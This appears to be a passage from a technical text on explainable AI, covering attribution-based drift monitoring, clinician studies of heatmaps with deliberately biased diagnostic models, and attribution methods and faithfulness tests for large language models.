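A fall in accuracy is the surest sign that a model in use has a problem, but measuring accuracy requires the right answers. In fraud detection or lending, these may arrive weeks or months after the prediction. Attributions can be computed from just the inputs and the model, so monitoring software can sample incoming inputs, average the absolute value of each feature's attributions, and raise an alarm if an average moves too far from its value in training.

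In *Monitoring feature attributions*, Taly and Sato (2021) describe a failure that Google found this way. In October 2019, the engineer Claudiu Gruia received an alert that one feature had become much less important in a model that recommends content to billions of people. The model's accuracy had also fallen sharply. Another team produced the feature, and a change to that team's infrastructure had left the value missing for many inputs. After Gruia retrained the model, two other features became more important in place of the first, and the model's quality recovered.

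The account gives no figures, and it appeared in a post announcing that Google's cloud customers could use the same kind of monitoring. A count of missing values would probably have revealed the problem too, but the attributions also indicated how much the missing feature mattered to the model. The fault was in the data supply, so the case isn't an example of finding wrong logic.

A small example shows why the size of an attribution is useful here. Suppose a recommendation model computes

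$$0.5a+0.3b+0.01c,$$

where each feature is 0 or 1 and the baseline is all zeros. The IG score of each feature is then its coefficient times its value. In training, $a$ is 1 for 60 per cent of inputs, $b$ for 50 per cent, and $c$ for none, so the average scores are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.

Now a software fault sets three quarters of the positive values of $a$ to zero, and the average score of $a$ falls by 0.225 to 0.075. At the same time, $c$ changes from 0 to 1 for every input, and its average score rises from 0 to 0.01. Together these changes lower the average output from 0.45 to 0.235. A check on the features' values would flag $c$ as having changed most, but the attributions correctly show that $a$ caused the fall, and the engineer can see this on the first day without any labels.

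Taly and Sato also point out that all features, whether numbers or images, get scores in the same units, so one kind of threshold works for all of them. They add that an engineer can sum the scores of related features, such as those describing a house's location in a model that predicts prices, and monitor the total.

### What the alarm detects and misses

Average attributions can also reveal a change in how features occur together, which checks on each feature separately would miss. In the skin-cancer example, half the training photographs are $(0,0)$, with neither a lesion nor a ruler, and half are $(1,1)$, with both. Suppose that after release, half the photographs show a cancerous lesion without a ruler and half show a ruler on healthy skin. Lesions and rulers each still appear in half the photographs, but every photograph now comes from the coverage gap. The table gives average absolute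 scores from a baseline of zeros.

| Model | Lesion and ruler scores before | Lesion and ruler scores after | Correct after the change | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion-only | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | All | No |
| Ruler-only | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | None | No |
| Average | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | Undecided | No |
| Both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 | Half | Yes |
| Either | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | Half | Yes |

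The alarm correctly warns about the "both" and "either" models, which validation data could not distinguish from a good one. It gives no warning about the ruler-only model, which is now wrong on every photograph. That model relies on rulers as much as before, and only the relation between rulers and cancer has changed. Taly and Sato point out this weakness for linear models, whose attributions hardly change if each feature on its own hardly changes. To catch this failure, a developer could track how often rulers and lesions occur together, or have a few photographs labeled.

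Taly and Sato also describe a failure involving a feature that the model wrongly ignores. The right answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, but the model outputs only the first feature. The model is always right in training, where the second feature is always 0, and always wrong in use, where that feature is always 1. The second feature's attribution score is zero throughout. Monitoring feature values would catch this change, so they recommend monitoring both feature values and attributions.

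The same model can also produce a false alarm. If every input in use has a first feature of 1 and a second feature of 0, the first feature's average score rises from 0.5 to 1, even though the model answers every input correctly.

Averaging can hide changes in a feature's scores. If a feature's score changes from 0.3 to −0.3 on every input, its average absolute score stays the same, although the feature now pushes the output in the opposite direction. Comparing the full distributions of scores, which Taly and Sato mention as an alternative, would reveal this change. Rare inputs are harder to detect. If one input in a hundred is of a new kind and a feature's score on it is higher by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.005. An alarm based on averages can therefore miss a small coverage gap for the same reason that validation accuracy does.

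When an alarm leads to retraining, the developer should repeat the perturbation tests. Google's retrained model relied more on two other features, so tests of the old model would have poorly predicted what happens when those features fail. Amazon also offers attribution monitoring with alerts above a chosen threshold, but AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* states that the company does not plan to add new capabilities to the service.

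### Helping clinicians judge single predictions

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice when a model has a bad reason for its advice. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They assessed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

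Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. For the next six, they received model predictions, and about half the clinicians also received heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

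The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who had heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the table differs slightly because of rounding). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance. The interval also makes it unlikely that the heatmaps undid the whole 11-point loss.

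Jabbour explained in The Hospitalist that the bad heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness, and that the researchers had expected participants to notice. But if a heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, for example, the clinician also had to work out that the model was using signs of age. Most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

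The study was a web survey of relatively young clinicians, and doctors caring for real patients might take more time over a strange prediction. But the planted biases were extreme, and subtler ones would probably be harder to notice. The 200 people who judged dog-breed models had a similar difficulty. Heatmaps made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the faulty models.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites the 9.1-point loss in arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. The comparison between the two groups doesn't support that claim, because clinicians without heatmaps lost even more accuracy. The heatmaps didn't protect clinicians from the bias, but the comparison shows no sign that they made it worse.

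### When explanations help

Heatmaps have helped in other studies. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Julian Senoner and colleagues asked radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Average balanced accuracy was 79.1 per cent for radiologists who saw only the AI's predictions and 83.8 per cent for those who also saw heatmaps, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

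Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the lesions. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on images with a lesion and accuracy on images without one, so the whole gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that accuracy on images without a lesion rose from about 68 to 77 per cent.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses this result to argue that explanations can help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, even if they do not reliably reveal spurious cues. This seems a plausible way to reconcile the two studies. A radiologist can check the spot a heatmap highlights for the supposed lesion. But if a model raises its estimate of pneumonia because the patient is old, no spot on the X-ray will show whether the prediction is right.

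Results in the wider literature are also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The review covers many kinds of explanation, and only two of its 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

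Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and found that attributions were more often associated with better opinions of the AI among clinicians than with better decisions. Explanations based on similar examples or named concepts had somewhat better results, although the reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile. Whether clinicians like an explanation is therefore a poor measure of its value. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier work in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it anyway.

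An explanation can even improve decisions in a validation study and worsen them on uncovered inputs. Suppose people answer a yes/no question with a model's help. Without heatmaps, they accept 80 per cent of its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Heatmaps make the model more persuasive, and the figures rise to 90 and 60 per cent. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from

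$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.6=0.78$$

to $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.4=0.85$. If the model is right only half the time on some uncovered kind of input, the share falls from 0.70 to 0.65. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations will protect its patients should therefore measure how often clinicians accept correct and wrong advice separately, and include cases on which the model is known to fail.

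Warnings and training may not be enough to prevent excessive reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that training in AI literacy did not eliminate it in a study of diagnosis with language models. The paper also describes evidence that people tend to use mental shortcuts instead of examining explanations closely. Interfaces that force users to think before accepting advice can reduce this, but they are less convenient.

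### Long outputs from language models

Large language models make all these uses harder. IG explains one number, but a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens generated before it, so each token needs its own explanation. With 50 steps per token, explaining a 500-token answer requires 25,000 gradient calculations.

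A common approach is to add up each prompt word's direct influence on the generated tokens. This leaves out influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. If a model gets a patient's age wrong in its first sentence and bases its diagnosis on that sentence, the prompt word that caused the mistake may have little direct influence on the diagnosis.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence as follows:

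1. For each generated token, compute attribution scores for the prompt and for all earlier generated tokens. IG or another method can supply the scores.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they sum to 1.
3. Trace the influence of generated tokens back through the tokens that influenced them, until all of it belongs to the prompt.

Suppose the prompt contains the words A and B, and the model generates C and then D. Of the influence on C, 0.8 comes from A and 0.2 from B. Of the direct influence on D, 0.9 comes from C and 0.1 from B. The graph also includes influence that passes through C, so A's influence on D is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, and B's is $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. Counting only direct influence would give A no influence on D.

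The graphs improved scores on faithfulness tests by up to 40 per cent on average, across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that require several steps of reasoning. A drawback for finding wrong logic is that setting negative scores to zero removes every word that pushed the model away from its answer. Walker and Ewetz zero these scores because they can make the totals unstable, and they present the graph as a simplified account of influence, not a direct description of the model's computation.

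### Memory and disputed tests

Computing gradients for a large model also takes a lot of memory, so Basu and Chakraborty left IG out of their tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters. But Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran IG on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using one 48-gigabyte graphics processor. They also ran it on a 70-billion-parameter model by compressing its weights to four bits each.

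For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, IG took 6.45 seconds per film review, compared with 0.63 for multiplying the input by its gradient and 0.31 for using the model's attention weights. That is fast enough to inspect a sample of inputs, but slow for monitoring millions. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps along the path, which was far too few for Swain and Singhi's image classifier, so anyone copying the setting should check completeness first.

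Researchers also disagree about how to test whether the scores are faithful. One test randomly keeps or removes each word, with higher-scoring words more likely to be kept, and measures how well the remaining words preserve the model's output. Huang and Chan found that random scores beat IG on this test, 0.132 to 0.089. The comparison was unfair because the random scores were higher on average, so the test kept about 80 words per review with them and about 18 with IG's scores.

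They corrected this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 for two words keep 45 per cent of them on average, while the square roots of those scores, 0.9 and 0.3, keep 60 per cent. They repeated the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and combined the results.

After the correction, IG beat random scores on all three models at choosing words to keep, with 0.60 against 0.51 on the 70-billion-parameter model. When the test removed the high-scoring words and measured how much the output changed, IG beat random scores on one of the two smaller models, tied with them on the other, and did slightly worse on the largest, with 0.37 against 0.38. No attribution method was best on every test and model. A developer who wants to use IG on a language model should therefore compare it with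 random scores on that model before relying on its attributions.

A person can't judge whether an attribution is faithful just by looking at it. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between how faithful attributions were and how much they overlapped with the words people considered important.

### Training a language model to be explainable

Another approach is to design a model so that its attributions are more likely to be faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs whose outputs can be traced to words in the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to training data. It was trained to fill in masked words, so a mask can serve as its baseline.

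The model also has a layer that represents concepts, drawn partly from a library of over 33,000. Each output score is the exact sum of the contributions from this layer and from a remainder that the concepts don't explain. A developer can strengthen or weaken a concept and observe how the output changes, so the layer can be used both to explain an output and to test that explanation. The layer makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

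An exact sum shows how much each concept contributed to an output, but it does not guarantee that the model detected the concept for a good reason. A concept labelled "pneumonia" could still respond to a hospital's name in the patient's notes. To check for this, the developer would have to change the name and run the model again, as with any other suspected cue.

Many organisations also use models that they cannot retrain. If the supplier provides only the model's outputs, these organisations cannot compute IG either and have to rely on changing the prompt.
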